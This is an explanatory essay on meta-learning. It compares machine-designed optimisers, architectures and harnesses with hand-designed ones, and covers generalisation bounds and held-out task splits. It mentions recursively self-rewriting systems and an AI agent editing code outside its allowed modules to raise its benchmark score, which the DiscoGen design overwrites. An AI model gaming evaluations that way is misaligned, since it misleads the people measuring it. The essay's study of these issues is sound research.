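# Are machine-designed learning systems more robust and general than hand-designed ones?

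## What a meta-learner is and what it designs

A machine-learning system gets better at a task by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside its model, to fit data. People normally design the rest of the system, including the layout of the network, the formula that turns an error into a change in the parameters, and the code that runs the finished model. In meta-learning, or learning to learn, researchers use a computer search to make some of these decisions. This search, called a meta-learner, tries candidate learning systems on tasks, measures how well each one does, and uses the results to produce better candidates. People can then use the resulting design in place of a hand-made one. Whether they should depends on how well it does on tasks that were not part of the search and how well it holds up when conditions change.

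### Inner and outer loops

A search for optimisers is a good first example because every part of it is small. An optimiser is a neural network's update rule, the procedure that turns experience into changes to the network's parameters. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which the error rises for each parameter and how steeply, and moves the parameter the other way. Adam, a widely used hand-designed optimiser, keeps running averages of each gradient and of its square, and sets the step by dividing the first average by the square root of the second.

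Bello, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Optimizer Search with Reinforcement Learning*, set a machine to look for something better. They wrote a small language in which five choices make an update rule:

$$\Delta w = \lambda \cdot b\big(u_1(op_1),\, u_2(op_2)\big)$$

Here Δw is the change to a parameter w, and λ is the learning rate, the overall size of the steps. op₁ and op₂ might be the gradient or its running average. u₁ and u₂ each transform one of these quantities, for instance by taking its square root or its sign, and b combines the two results, perhaps by dividing one by the other. One group of these five choices is enough to express Adam. Longer rules chain up to four groups, and the team's search spaces typically held between a million and a hundred billion rules.

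A small neural network, the controller, generates a rule. A worker machine then uses the rule to train a two-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The worker briefly tries seven learning rates, picks the best, and trains for five epochs (passes through the training images). This training process is the inner loop, in which one learning system trains on one task.

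The classifier's accuracy on 5,000 other images then becomes the controller's reward. The controller learns from this reward through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a hand-designed reinforcement-learning rule that makes rewarded choices more likely while keeping each change in behaviour small. This process is the outer loop, the search that changes the learning system based on inner-loop results. The grader is whatever produces the score used to judge a candidate, in this case an accuracy measurement.

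Each candidate generally took less than ten minutes, and a search on 100 ordinary processors typically converged within a day. One rule it found, PowerSign, multiplies the gradient by e (about 2.7) when the gradient and its running average have the same sign, and divides it by e when the signs differ.

### The two-level problem

Hospedales, Antoniou and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-Learning in Neural Networks*, write the arrangement as one optimisation inside another. With slightly lighter notation:

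$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{M} L^{\text{meta}}\big(\theta_i^*(\omega),\, \omega,\, D_i^{\text{val}}\big)$$

$$\text{where}\quad \theta_i^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta} L^{\text{task}}\big(\theta,\, \omega,\, D_i^{\text{train}}\big)$$

- ω is the design under search, and ω* the best one found. In the example it is the update rule.
- M is the number of tasks that guide the search, and i numbers them.
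- θ stands for the parameters of the model in the inner loop, and θᵢ*(ω) for the parameters that training on task i arrives at under design ω.
- Dᵢ^train is the data for that training, and Dᵢ^val is separate data from the same task for scoring the result.
- L^task is the error that the inner loop reduces, and L^meta the error that the outer loop reduces. The example's outer loop maximises accuracy, which comes to the same thing.
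- "arg min" means "the value that makes the following expression smallest".

The levels are not equals. The inner loop works under whatever ω the outer loop hands down and cannot change it.

The inner arg min is an idealisation. If training always reached the true minimum, the choice of optimiser would hardly matter. In practice, θᵢ* means the parameters at which training stopped, which in the example was after five epochs. Bello and colleagues would have preferred to train every classifier to the end, but that was impractical, so their search rewarded rules that work well over five epochs on one small network.

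It also used a single task, so M was 1. Hospedales and colleagues allow this as a limiting case, though most work in the field draws on a family of related tasks. Either way, the sum covers only the discovery tasks (meta-training tasks, in the papers), whose results guide the outer loop. It excludes held-out tasks (meta-test tasks), which never influence the search. Gains on the discovery tasks can therefore shrink or vanish on other tasks. This is meta-overfitting, and Hospedales and colleagues call it relatively common, especially where the discovery tasks are few.

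*Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of how to divide datasets properly between development and evaluation. A new error function for image classifiers is developed on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, then judged by training a classifier on CIFAR-100.

### Four kinds of product

The letter ω can stand for almost any part of a learning system, including its starting parameters. Four kinds of machine-made design compete most directly with well-known human ones.

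A network architecture is the plan of a network: its layers, their sizes and their connections. A search can represent it as a configuration string, much like the update rules above. In *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a controller generated 12,800 architectures, and the researchers chose the one whose trained network had the best validation accuracy on CIFAR-10. Machine-designed architectures are often compared with the transformer, the human-designed architecture behind today's large language models. In a transformer, each element of a sequence draws on the others according to learned weights.

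An optimiser is either a formula, like PowerSign, or a learned optimiser, which is a neural network trained to take in the gradient and output the parameter change. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned optimiser called OPEN, which handles each parameter of the model separately. Its inputs include the gradient, six running averages of the gradient, how far training has progressed and the depth of the parameter's layer.

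Reinforcement-learning update rules change an agent's policy, the function that picks its actions, using rewards instead of correct answers. PPO is the standard hand-designed example. A learned rule, usually a neural network or a short program, can replace all or part of the update. Learned Policy Gradient is a network whose inputs include the rewards along a stretch of experience and the probabilities of the actions taken. Learned Policy Optimisation replaces only the term in PPO that penalises large policy changes.

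The representation affects how many candidates a search evaluates. Goldie and colleagues report that evolving formulas for the optimiser Lion required evaluating 30,000 candidates in a single run, while searches in which a language model writes the candidates as code evaluate on the order of tens.

A harness is the code around a language model that controls its search, memory, tools and checks. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, define it as the structure that organises calls to the model and to outside resources. It is represented as ordinary program text, including the prompts. The language model's parameters usually stay frozen, so the inner loop may involve no training, only running the model inside the harness on a task such as repairing a bug.

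### Fixed searches, self-rewriting searches and adaptation

Bello and colleagues used a controller to search for optimisers that could replace Adam, and trained it with Adam on a PPO objective. The controller's parameters changed as it learned which candidate rules scored well, but Adam and the objective stayed the same however good those rules became, so the search procedure was fixed. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) likewise treats a system that accumulates optimiser statistics under an unchanged procedure as executing that procedure rather than revising it.

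To become a self-improving meta-learner, it would have to put a discovered rule such as PowerSign in Adam's place, train the controller with that, and carry on. Something close to this exists. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes work by Metz and colleagues from 2021 in which learned optimisers, starting from random parameters, train one another and speed up their own training as they get better. Liu and colleagues have a compact notation for the difference:

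$$X^{(k+1)} = I^{(k)}\big(X^{(k)};\, \Phi^{(k)}\big)$$

X is the thing being modified, k is its version number, Φ is the feedback from trying it, and I is the improver, the whole mechanism that generates, tests and accepts changes. In a fixed search, I is the same at every k, whereas in a self-improving search X includes I, so I can change too.

Systems can rewrite themselves to different degrees. A system may be able to edit how it generates changes but not the rule for accepting them. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes the procedure for modifying agents editable and compares this with a version in which the procedure is frozen. The comparison is needed because even a fixed search finds better designs the longer it runs, and Liu and colleagues warn that stronger results alone do not establish that the search mechanism has evolved.

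Adaptation also differs from meta-learning. A language model that picks up a new task from a few examples in its prompt is learning, in a sense, but only its working memory changes. Its parameters stay the same, and nobody is searching over designs. Kirsch (2025), in *Automating AI Research*, treats this in-context learning as an inner loop that runs inside the network's activations. It is easy to confuse with meta-learning because an outer loop may have produced the ability. Kirsch, for example, trained transformers on large numbers of artificial tasks until they could learn unfamiliar ones from examples. But that outer loop has already stopped when the model adapts to a new prompt.

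Ordinary transfer learning, in which a model trains on one dataset and then trains further on another, is also not meta-learning. Hospedales and colleagues point out that it has no outer objective that measures how well the later learning goes.

Most of the evidence on machine-made designs comes from searches whose procedure is fixed. If such a search produces a good optimiser, that is evidence about that optimiser, but very little evidence about systems that rewrite their own search.

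### From proof to testing

The idea of a search that rewrites itself is as old as the field. Hospedales and colleagues trace the first appearance of meta-learning in the literature to 1987, the year of Jürgen Schmidhuber's diploma thesis. According to the thesis abstract, which Langdon reproduces in a bibliography of genetic programming, a system should treat every problem as at least two: solving it, and improving the strategies for solving it. The system should also not stop at the first level of improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026), Schmidhuber recalls applying genetic programming, the evolution of computer programs by variation and selection, to itself. He acknowledged in the thesis that his experiments showed no concrete case of self-reference and that the computers of the day were too weak to make one likely.

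Schmidhuber (2003) then gave the idea a strict mathematical form in *Gödel Machines*. A Gödel machine starts with a possibly poor program for acting in its environment and a program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, whatever is known of the environment, and a utility function, such as expected reward over the rest of its life. The proof searcher generates candidate rewrites of the machine's code, each paired with an attempted proof. The machine runs a rewrite, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher, only after proving that making it now yields more utility than leaving the code alone. Leaving the code alone would let the searcher keep looking for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that making this rewrite now is better than waiting for one of those, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

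A Gödel machine must ignore every improvement whose benefit it cannot prove with the time and memory it has, which for modern systems means nearly all of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of an extra testing tool for a coding agent, which may help with one setup and confuse the agent in another. Their system still rewrites itself but replaces the proof with trials on coding benchmarks. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace it with a statistical certificate, accepting a change only if the evidence keeps the total risk of error across all changes within a limit. Schmidhuber's self-modifying programs of the 1990s already kept or dropped changes according to measured reward, years before the Gödel machine.

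A Gödel machine's proof would cover the machine's whole expected future if the axioms were right, whereas a test covers only the tasks and conditions that someone tried. A design chosen by testing can therefore perform worse than expected on a different task, or on the same task under different conditions.

### Generalisation and robustness

Generalisation is how well a design performs on held-out tasks. The term means little unless we know how much those tasks differ from the ones used to develop the design. For an optimiser developed on CIFAR-10, classifying another set of photographs is a much smaller change than machine translation.

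Robustness is how little performance falls under disturbance, such as corrupted inputs, other random seeds, other settings or longer training. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019) defines it as the difference between E(S) and E(δ(S)), where S is the learning system, E measures its correctness, and δ(S) is the same system after a disturbance to its data, learning program or underlying software. The literature does not always distinguish robustness from generalisation. *A.I. Robustness* (2022) notes that researchers' descriptions of natural disturbances overlap with "distribution shift", a change in the kind of data a model receives. A clearer convention for judging designs is to test generalisation with a new task, and robustness with the old task under worse or merely different conditions.

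Suppose the optimiser search returns a rule that trains a translation model as well as it trained the CIFAR-10 classifier, but only at a learning rate of 0.01. At 0.02, training collapses. This rule generalises to a very different task but is fragile. Suppose another search returns a rule that brings the classifier to the same accuracy at any learning rate from 0.001 to 0.1, with any random seed, on blurred pictures, and over 300 epochs as well as five. This rule is robust, but it doesn't generalise if it trains the translation model much worse than Adam does. Robustness alone also doesn't make a rule useful, since a rule that never changes a parameter leaves the classifier guessing at about 10% accuracy under any disturbance.

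Real experiments often mix the two. After their search, Bello and colleagues ran dozens of the top rules for up to 300 epochs on Wide ResNet, a much larger image network. If a rule failed there, the longer training or the new network might have been the cause, and we can't tell which from the run. The team also used these runs to filter the rules, which made Wide ResNet part of the search. Their later trials on ImageNet and English–German translation, with the controller switched off, are closer to a test of generalisation.

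## Why machine design might or might not give more general learners

### The argument from history

One argument for handing design over to machines comes from the history of the field. Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, used it to make the case for algorithms that would learn everything needed for general AI, including the architecture, the update rule and the training tasks. It has four steps:

1. People who want an intelligent system first try to program it by hand. Then they hand-code some parts and let a machine learn how to use them. Eventually, with enough data and computing power, they let the machine learn the whole system.
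2. The fully learned system often performs better, and it is easier to apply to new problems.
3. The same shift has begun in the machinery of learning, as searches take over the choice of architectures, settings and update rules.
4. Learned learning systems will therefore replace hand-designed ones in time, and they could generalise better.

Clune's clearest example is computer vision. Early researchers tried to program vision directly, with poor results. Later ones wrote detectors for edges and textures and trained a classifier on the output. From about 2012, neural networks that learned their own features from images did better, and they could learn suitable features for many vision tasks. As evidence for machine-designed learning systems, Clune cited architecture searches that had produced the best results of their day on CIFAR and ImageNet, which people had already spent years optimising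 for. He also cited biological evolution, an outer loop that produced the human mind without being intelligent itself.

The vision example is about the inner loop, though. The networks of 2012 learned their features, but people had designed their layers and update rule. The architecture searches are more direct evidence, but only about accuracy on standard sets of photographs. A design can score higher there and still do worse on blurred pictures, with a new random seed or in a longer run, so higher scores don't show that it is more robust. Evolution proves that an outer loop can produce a general learner, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run one. Clune calls the computation evolution needed unfathomable. He expected hand-built systems to be more useful in the near to middle term, and he was highly uncertain about his guess that the automated route would reach general AI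 first.

### The argument from human bias

*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) gives a different reason to automate more of the design. Most searches combine expert-made parts, such as well-known network layers, and assume that backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, will train the result. These parts bias the search towards designs like existing ones and rule out others altogether. A search that starts from plain arithmetic should be freer to find something new.

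The team tried this with a search whose procedure stayed fixed. Each candidate is a short program with three functions: one sets up the memory, one makes predictions, and one learns from the correct answers. The programs are built from 65 operations at roughly the level of high-school mathematics, with no derivatives or machine-learning concepts. All the programs start empty. In each cycle the search discards the oldest program, draws a few others at random, and adds a randomly altered copy of the best of those drawn.

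In one experiment, the kind of program that evolution produced depended on the number of discovery tasks. Each task was to reproduce the outputs of a small "teacher" network with random weights, and programs could use only the operations that a two-layer network needs. With a single task, evolution produced a program that used the teacher's prediction formula with the teacher's weights written in as constants, which made it useless for any other teacher. With 100 tasks, each with a different teacher, fixed weights no longer worked, and evolution produced a program that learns its weights by backpropagation.

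With the longer list of operations and pairs of CIFAR-10 classes as the tasks, the best evolved program reached 84.1% accuracy on unseen images. A two-layer network trained by gradient descent reached 82.2%, after tuning with the same total computation. The program was also more accurate than this network on house numbers, shrunken ImageNet pictures and photographs of clothing, by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. The network was a weak baseline, however, because neither it nor the program used convolution, an operation central to many of the best image networks, which the search space could not express.

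The program also needed human help to generalise this far. Real and colleagues retuned all its constants for full-size images. Sometimes they had to rewrite a line by hand, because evolution had used an expression whose value happened to be a good setting for the discovery tasks.

Evolution also fitted its programs to the conditions of the search. A shrinking learning rate appeared in all 30 runs when training lasted only 10 epochs, but in just 3 of 30 when it lasted 100. Random noise inside the network, which can prevent overfitting, appeared in 8 of 30 runs when there were 80 training images and in none when there were 800. This fitting helps on new tasks with the same conditions, but it can hurt when the conditions change.

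### No free lunch

Suppose a task consists of three yes-or-no labels, and a learner sees the first two and has to predict the third. There are eight such tasks. Whatever the first two labels are, the third is "yes" in one task and "no" in the other, so every prediction rule gets exactly four of the eight right.

The no-free-lunch theorems extend this to learning and search in general. If every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms do equally well on unseen cases. An algorithm that beats random search on some problems must lose to it by the same total amount on the rest. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that nobody has to believe that all problems are equally likely. He shows that, whatever the mix of problems, an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the ones it is applied to.

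Learning from past tasks does not exempt a meta-learner from this. Wolpert imagines two professors who each propose search algorithms. Professor Smith's have beaten Professor Jones's on most problems so far. Without some assumption about which problems come next, that record gives no reason to expect Smith's algorithms to keep winning. The same holds for a design that won on the tasks used to discover it. Averaged over all the worlds that might have produced those results, an outer loop that kept the worst candidate would do as well as one that kept the best. We therefore have to specify a range of tasks when we call one learner "more general" than another.

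The best reply is that real tasks are nothing like a random draw from all possible tasks. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by the length of the shortest program that outputs a dataset. Almost all possible datasets have no program much shorter than themselves, and nothing can learn from them, but real datasets compress well. The team also turned each row of data tables, on subjects such as airline delays and clicks, into an image with one pixel per feature, and trained a small convolutional network on these images. The network classified them well even though they had no spatial structure. This suggests that a preference for simple patterns carries over between very different fields.

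Wolpert had already replied that arguments of this type rest on the assumption that simple problems are more likely, and that finding some algorithms do better on simple problems is consistent with the theorems. The two sides disagree less about the mathematics than about its relevance. For practical purposes Goldblum and colleagues have the better case, since people want learners for real tasks, which share structure. But this doesn't favour machine design in particular, because their own examples of broadly useful learners, convolutional networks and transformers, are human designs.

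The theorems also have little bearing on robustness. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish problems on which a learner generalises poorly from altered or adversarial inputs on which a trained model fails.

### The field as an outer loop

Adam and the transformer are also products of a search, carried out by people. Thousands of researchers tried these designs on their own problems, kept them where they worked, and published variants. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) traces Adam's development from plain gradient descent (1951) through momentum (1964), AdaGrad (2011) and RMSProp (2012), and describes it as decades of manual engineering. Wolpert makes a similar point about the travelling salesman problem, the problem of finding the shortest route through a set of cities. Researchers have put thousands of person-years into it, and presumably their algorithms now fit the kinds of route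 problem they care about. A meta-learner with a few dozen discovery tasks is competing with designs that came out of all this informal selection.

A search can also inherit the benefits of human selection by starting from a human design. In *ADAPT for Science* (2026), AI agents start with a version of Adam and evolve an optimisation procedure for designing scientific detectors. On eight held-out detector layouts, the full system reached an average loss of 0.204, compared with 0.452 for the best fixed optimiser, another relative of Adam. It had the lowest loss on all eight. But the system also used past solutions to choose its starting points, so we can't credit the whole gain to the evolved optimiser. The held-out layouts were also the same kind of problem as the ones used for discovery, so the result shows that a search can build on human selection within one field. It doesn't show whether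 the evolved procedure kept Adam's usefulness in other fields, which every change that helps with detectors might reduce.

### Limits of the search

A search can only find designs in its search space, which people still define. A space narrow enough to search efficiently will mostly contain variations on known ideas, while good designs become extremely rare in a space wide enough to include radically different ones. Real and colleagues found that even for simple linear regression, in a space restricted to make the search easier, only about one random program in ten million matched a hand-designed learner. Human choices also limited their wider space. Its programs handle one example at a time, which makes it hard to discover any method that works on batches of examples, and they have no loops, so evolution has to discover each layer of a deep network separately.

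Language models may let machine design go beyond a fixed set of parts, because they can write candidate systems as ordinary code. But they learned to program from human work, so their designs may still reflect human habits.

How a search moves from one candidate to the next also affects what it can find. DiscoRL, a machine-discovered reinforcement-learning rule from 2025, came from a search that repeatedly made small changes to the rule, based on estimates of how they would affect the agents learning under it. A long series of small improvements may never reach an idea that helps only when all its parts are present. Evolution has an advantage here because it keeps many candidates at once and can make larger random changes. In AutoML-Zero, it started from empty programs and reached backpropagation, with useful partial discoveries along the way.

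Both objections weaken the hope that machine design will produce radically new ideas more than the hope that it will produce more general learners. A slightly modified Adam that works on more tasks than Adam would be more general, even if nobody found the change surprising.

### What theory says about learning from tasks

The statistical theory starts with a distribution over tasks, which *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) calls an "environment". The meta-learner receives some discovery tasks from this environment, with some examples of each, and picks a set of models for later learners to choose from. Baxter proved that if this set works well on enough discovery tasks, it will very probably work well on new tasks from the same environment.

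The guarantee requires many tasks and many examples of each, though under suitable conditions the number of examples needed per task falls as the number of tasks rises. It also covers only the average error across new tasks. If that average is 0.1, up to a fifth of the tasks could have an error of 0.5 or more.

The number of tasks that the theorem requires is enormous:

$$M \ge \frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{8C}{\delta}$$

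M is the number of discovery tasks, ε the largest acceptable gap between the error on those tasks and on new ones, δ the chance that the guarantee fails, and C a measure of how many choices the meta-learner has. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and no choice (C = 1), the formula requires about 130,000 tasks. *Provable Data Scaling Law for Meta Learning via Complexity Minimization* (2026) describes such bounds, which must hold for every candidate at once, as loose for deep learning. They help identify what reduces the error, but not how many tasks to collect.

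Later work separates the sources of error. Jose and Simeone (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Meta-Learning and Applications*, distinguish the uncertainty that comes from seeing few tasks from the uncertainty that comes from having little data on each. Xingtu Liu (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, adds the error that arises when new tasks come from a different distribution. In notation close to that used for the two-level problem:

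$$\text{gap} \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2 D} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\, I(\omega; Z)}{Mm}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 \sum_{i=1}^{M} I(\theta_i; Z_i \mid \omega)}{Mm}}$$

- The gap is the average difference between the error on the discovery tasks and on new tasks.
- D measures how much the new tasks differ from the discovery tasks.
- m is the number of examples in each of the M discovery tasks.
- I(ω; Z) is the information that the design ω carries about the discovery data Z. A design that has memorised its discovery tasks, like the program with the teacher's weights written into it, carries a lot.
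- I(θᵢ; Zᵢ | ω) is the information that the trained model θᵢ carries about its own task's data Zᵢ, given the design.
- σ reflects how widely the errors can vary.

Adding discovery tasks shrinks the part that contains I(ω; Z), provided the total information the design stores grows more slowly than the number of tasks. The part with the sum depends on the data per task, because the sum grows as tasks are added. Jose and Simeone show that this within-task part disappears from their bound if the outer loop scores each trained model on separate data from the same task.

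The D term contains neither M nor m, so if the new tasks are of a different kind, collecting more of the old kind won't reduce it. In reinforcement learning, Liu breaks D down into differences in starting states, in how the world responds to actions, and in rewards. He also considers a meta-learner that trains on a broad range of tasks but is then used on only a narrow part of that range. Adding tasks that have little to do with that part has limited benefit, and can make the bound worse. More discovery tasks are therefore a good sign only if the added tasks resemble the ones people will later care about.

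### How much 57 tasks can tell us

Simple arithmetic gives a feel for the sizes involved. Suppose a rule gets a score between 0 and 1 on each task, and that the tasks are independent random draws from the range we care about. Let s̄ be its average score on M tasks and μ its true average over the whole range. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by t or more:

$$P\big(|\bar{s}-\mu| \ge t\big) \le 2e^{-2Mt^2}$$

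For 95% confidence, we set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for t:

$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2M}}$$

The standard Atari benchmark for reinforcement learning has 57 games. With that many tasks, t is about 0.18, so a rule that averages 0.60 on them could have a true average anywhere from 0.42 to 0.78. With 103 tasks, t is about 0.13. Reducing t to 0.05 would take 738 tasks.

These figures apply to a single rule chosen before the test. If an outer loop chooses among 1,000 rules using the same 57 tasks, some will score well by luck, and the top scorer is more likely to be one of them. To guard against this, all 1,000 scores should be close to their true values at once, so each rule gets a thousandth of the 5% chance of error. The 2/0.05 in the formula becomes 2,000/0.05, and t rises to about 0.30.

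Even that assumes that someone wrote down the 1,000 rules beforehand. A real outer loop uses early scores to choose which rules to try next, so to be safe, the count should include every rule it could have reached. Bello and colleagues typically searched spaces of up to a hundred billion rules. For a space that large, t is about 0.50 with 57 tasks.

Considering more models widens the possible gap between validation and test error only slowly, because the bound on that gap depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. Goldblum and colleagues use this to argue that people can safely automate model selection. They calculate that after choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 validation examples, the gap will be below 3.4 percentage points with over 99% probability. (Their formula actually gives about 2.4.) But those examples all come from one classification problem. Support for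 a claim about new tasks depends on the number of tasks tested, and 57 is very few.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a worst-case bound because it allows for scores that swing between 0 and 1 from one task to the next. *Learning to Infer* (2026) derives an error that shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, much faster than the 1/√M above. This result assumes that tasks are independent and that a design's results vary less across tasks as its average approaches the best possible. The real uncertainty can therefore be well below 0.18, but confirming this requires measuring how much results vary across tasks.

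### When the tasks are related

Tasks can be related in two ways, with opposite effects. Baxter's tasks share structure, as recognising one face has much in common with recognising another. Without shared structure, a learner could learn nothing across tasks, and tasks that share it can still be drawn independently. Tasks that are near-copies cause problems, because the score on one largely determines the score on another.

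*Graph Cascades* (2026) includes a version of Hoeffding's inequality for scores that depend on each other. If each score depends on at most Δ others, N scores count as only N/(Δ + 1) independent ones. If the 57 tasks were really 19 groups of three close variants, Δ would be 2, the effective number of tasks would be 19, and t for a single fixed rule would rise from 0.18 to 0.31. For the best of 1,000 rules, t would rise from 0.30 to 0.53, so we could conclude very little.

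The Atari games overlap. Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, collected the published scores of 62 algorithms and found that results on five games predict an algorithm's median score over all 57 to within about 10%. Ten games capture 80% of the variation in logarithmic scores across the full set. These correlations describe how algorithms compare with one another, so they do not give a value for Δ, but they suggest that the 57 games provide much less information than 57 unrelated tasks would.

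The Atari games are also not a random sample from a larger population of tasks, so the figures above overstate how well a good average score predicts performance in other areas, such as robotics.

### Predictions to check

These arguments lead to several predictions about machine-made designs:

- With the same search and the same computing budget, more varied discovery tasks should give better results on held-out tasks. Adding near-copies should help much less.
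- A machine-made design's lead over a hand-designed baseline should shrink as the held-out tasks get further from the discovery tasks, because the baseline has had a wider informal selection. If the lead persists on distant tasks, that would be strong support for Clune's view.
- Designs with little room to memorise, such as short formulas, should lose less on new tasks than large learned networks found on the same discovery tasks.
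- Designs should cope best with disturbances that varied during the search. A rule that the outer loop only ever tested in short runs may well fail in long ones, even on a familiar task.
- A self-improving meta-learner should face the same limits as a fixed one. Jose and Simeone's bounds hold for any meta-learner, whether or not it rewrites itself. If it keeps reusing the same tasks to judge its own changes, its scores on those tasks should rise faster than its scores on held-out ones.

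## Separating the tasks used for discovery from the tasks used for testing

Checking these predictions requires held-out tasks that really had no influence on the search. A fair test has three stages:

1. Before the search, researchers fix the discovery tasks. If they intend to pick the final design from several candidates, they also set aside some tasks for making that choice, and these count as discovery tasks too.
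2. They hide the held-out tasks until the search is over and they have frozen the design. Nobody uses a held-out score to pick a candidate, adjust a setting or repair a line of code.
3. They test the frozen design at increasing distance from the discovery tasks: first on new tasks of the same kind, then on harder or larger ones, then on tasks of a different kind.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, applied the first two stages to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks for coding agents. They used 45 tasks for discovery, 10 for validation and 34 for the final test. In their fixed search procedure, a language model repeatedly revised a harness after seeing how it had performed. The average score on the 34 held-out tasks was 63.2 both before and after the search. Earlier studies of such searches had reported their final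 scores on the same benchmark tasks that guided the search.

The third stage matters because a design can still work when a task changes in one way and fail when it changes in another. *Discovering Practical Algorithms for Least Squares using Language Models* (2026) describes a search for faster ways to solve least-squares problems, which fit a linear formula to data. The discovery tasks covered two sizes and two levels of conditioning, which is how strongly small errors in the data distort the answer. The resulting algorithm was faster than all the baselines at other sizes and levels of conditioning, but it failed to meet stricter accuracy requirements than those used in the search.

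### Why a split inside each task is not enough

Machine-learning researchers routinely divide a dataset into training and test examples. This shows whether a trained model works on new examples from that dataset, but not whether the design that produced the model would work on another dataset. For instance, the AutoML-Zero program that had its teacher's weights written into it would have passed a test on held-out examples from its one task, however they were chosen.

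Goldie and colleagues point out that popular benchmarks for AI research agents, such as MLE-Bench and MLGym-Bench, use only this inner split. An agent develops a method on a known dataset and gets its final score from that dataset's test examples. The score is a reasonable measure of whether the agent can solve that particular problem, but weak evidence that it has found a good general algorithm.

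Scoring many candidates on the same tasks also inflates the best score. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, work out what happens if none of the candidates is better than the starting design. Each score contains some random error, and the search accepts any candidate whose score beats the current best. On average, a search through 99 such candidates accepts 4.2 of them and raises the best score by about 2.5 standard deviations of the error. On a fresh test, the average gain would be zero. Errors in real searches are often correlated, which changes these numbers, but a rising score on the discovery tasks still doesn't prove that anything has improved.

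### How DiscoGen builds a task

Goldie and colleagues created DiscoGen, a program that generates algorithm-discovery tasks and keeps the two sets of datasets apart. It works as follows:

1. It selects one of 14 domains, such as image classification or reinforcement learning. Each domain comes with working code and a collection of datasets, which in reinforcement learning are games and simulated robots.
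2. It marks some modules of the code as editable. These might be the optimiser, the network or the error function. The other modules keep a standard human implementation. The editable ones start either empty or with the human version.
3. It assigns each dataset to discovery or testing, or leaves it out.
4. It writes the code for the discovery datasets only. The agent edits its modules, trains models and sees the scores.
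5. Once the agent has finished, DiscoGen keeps the editable modules, overwrites everything else and writes new code for the held-out datasets.

In one such task, the agent has to write an error function and a network for reinforcement learning from scratch. It can experiment on a simulated walking robot called Ant and a simple road-crossing game called Freeway. Its code then has to train agents for a robot arm and for the survival game Craftax, which the agent has not been told about. The overwriting in the last step also removes any changes the agent made outside its own modules, including any that would have raised its score.

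The number of tasks in a domain is:

$$N = 6b\,S\,(2^m - 1), \qquad S = 3^d - 2 \cdot 2^d + 1$$

- The 6 covers two starting points (empty or human-written) for each of three possible goals: the best final score, the least energy or the least time.
- b is the number of versions of the base code, for instance with and without a network that has memory.
- m is the number of modules. Each is editable or fixed, and subtracting 1 removes the case in which all are fixed.
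- d is the number of datasets, and S is the number of ways to split them.

Each dataset can be used for discovery, held out for testing, or unused, which gives 3^d arrangements of d datasets. A valid split needs at least one discovery dataset and one held-out dataset, which rules out the 2^d arrangements with no discovery dataset and the 2^d with no held-out dataset. The arrangement that uses no datasets is in both groups but should be subtracted only once, so the number of valid splits is 3^d − 2 × 2^d + 1. Three datasets give 27 − 16 + 1 = 12 splits, six that use all three datasets and six that use only two. DiscoGen's continual-learning domain has three datasets, five modules and three versions of the base code, so it offers 6 × 3 × 31 × 12 = 6,696 tasks.

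Together, the domains offer about 99 billion tasks, but most are near-copies of one another. The tasks are combinations of just 97 datasets, and 98% of the tasks belong to one domain, multi-agent reinforcement learning. Goldie and colleagues recommend choosing a domain first and then a task within it, so that the largest domain doesn't supply nearly all the tasks.

### Agents against human code on DiscoBench

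DiscoBench is a fixed selection of DiscoGen tasks for comparing agents. Some of its held-out datasets are much more similar to its discovery datasets than others. In one domain, both sets are brain recordings from the same collection, made with different Sherlock Holmes books. In image classification, the discovery datasets include CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and flowers, while the held-out datasets include photographs of cars and a corrupted version of CIFAR-10. The corrupted version is closer to a test of robustness than of generalisation.

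Goldie and colleagues tested agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B, three open language models that newer ones have since surpassed. The models and their harness stayed the same throughout, so the search procedure was fixed. The baseline was the unedited human-written code.

The results are Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Two entrants "play" by comparing their scores on the same dataset. Everyone starts at 1000, the winner takes points from the loser, and an unexpected win earns more than an expected one. If R₁ and R₂ are the two ratings, the first entrant's expected share of wins is:

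$$E_1 = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_2 - R_1)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 400 points gives about 91%.

| Entrant | Elo on discovery datasets | Elo on held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 1129 | 1144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 892 | 931 |

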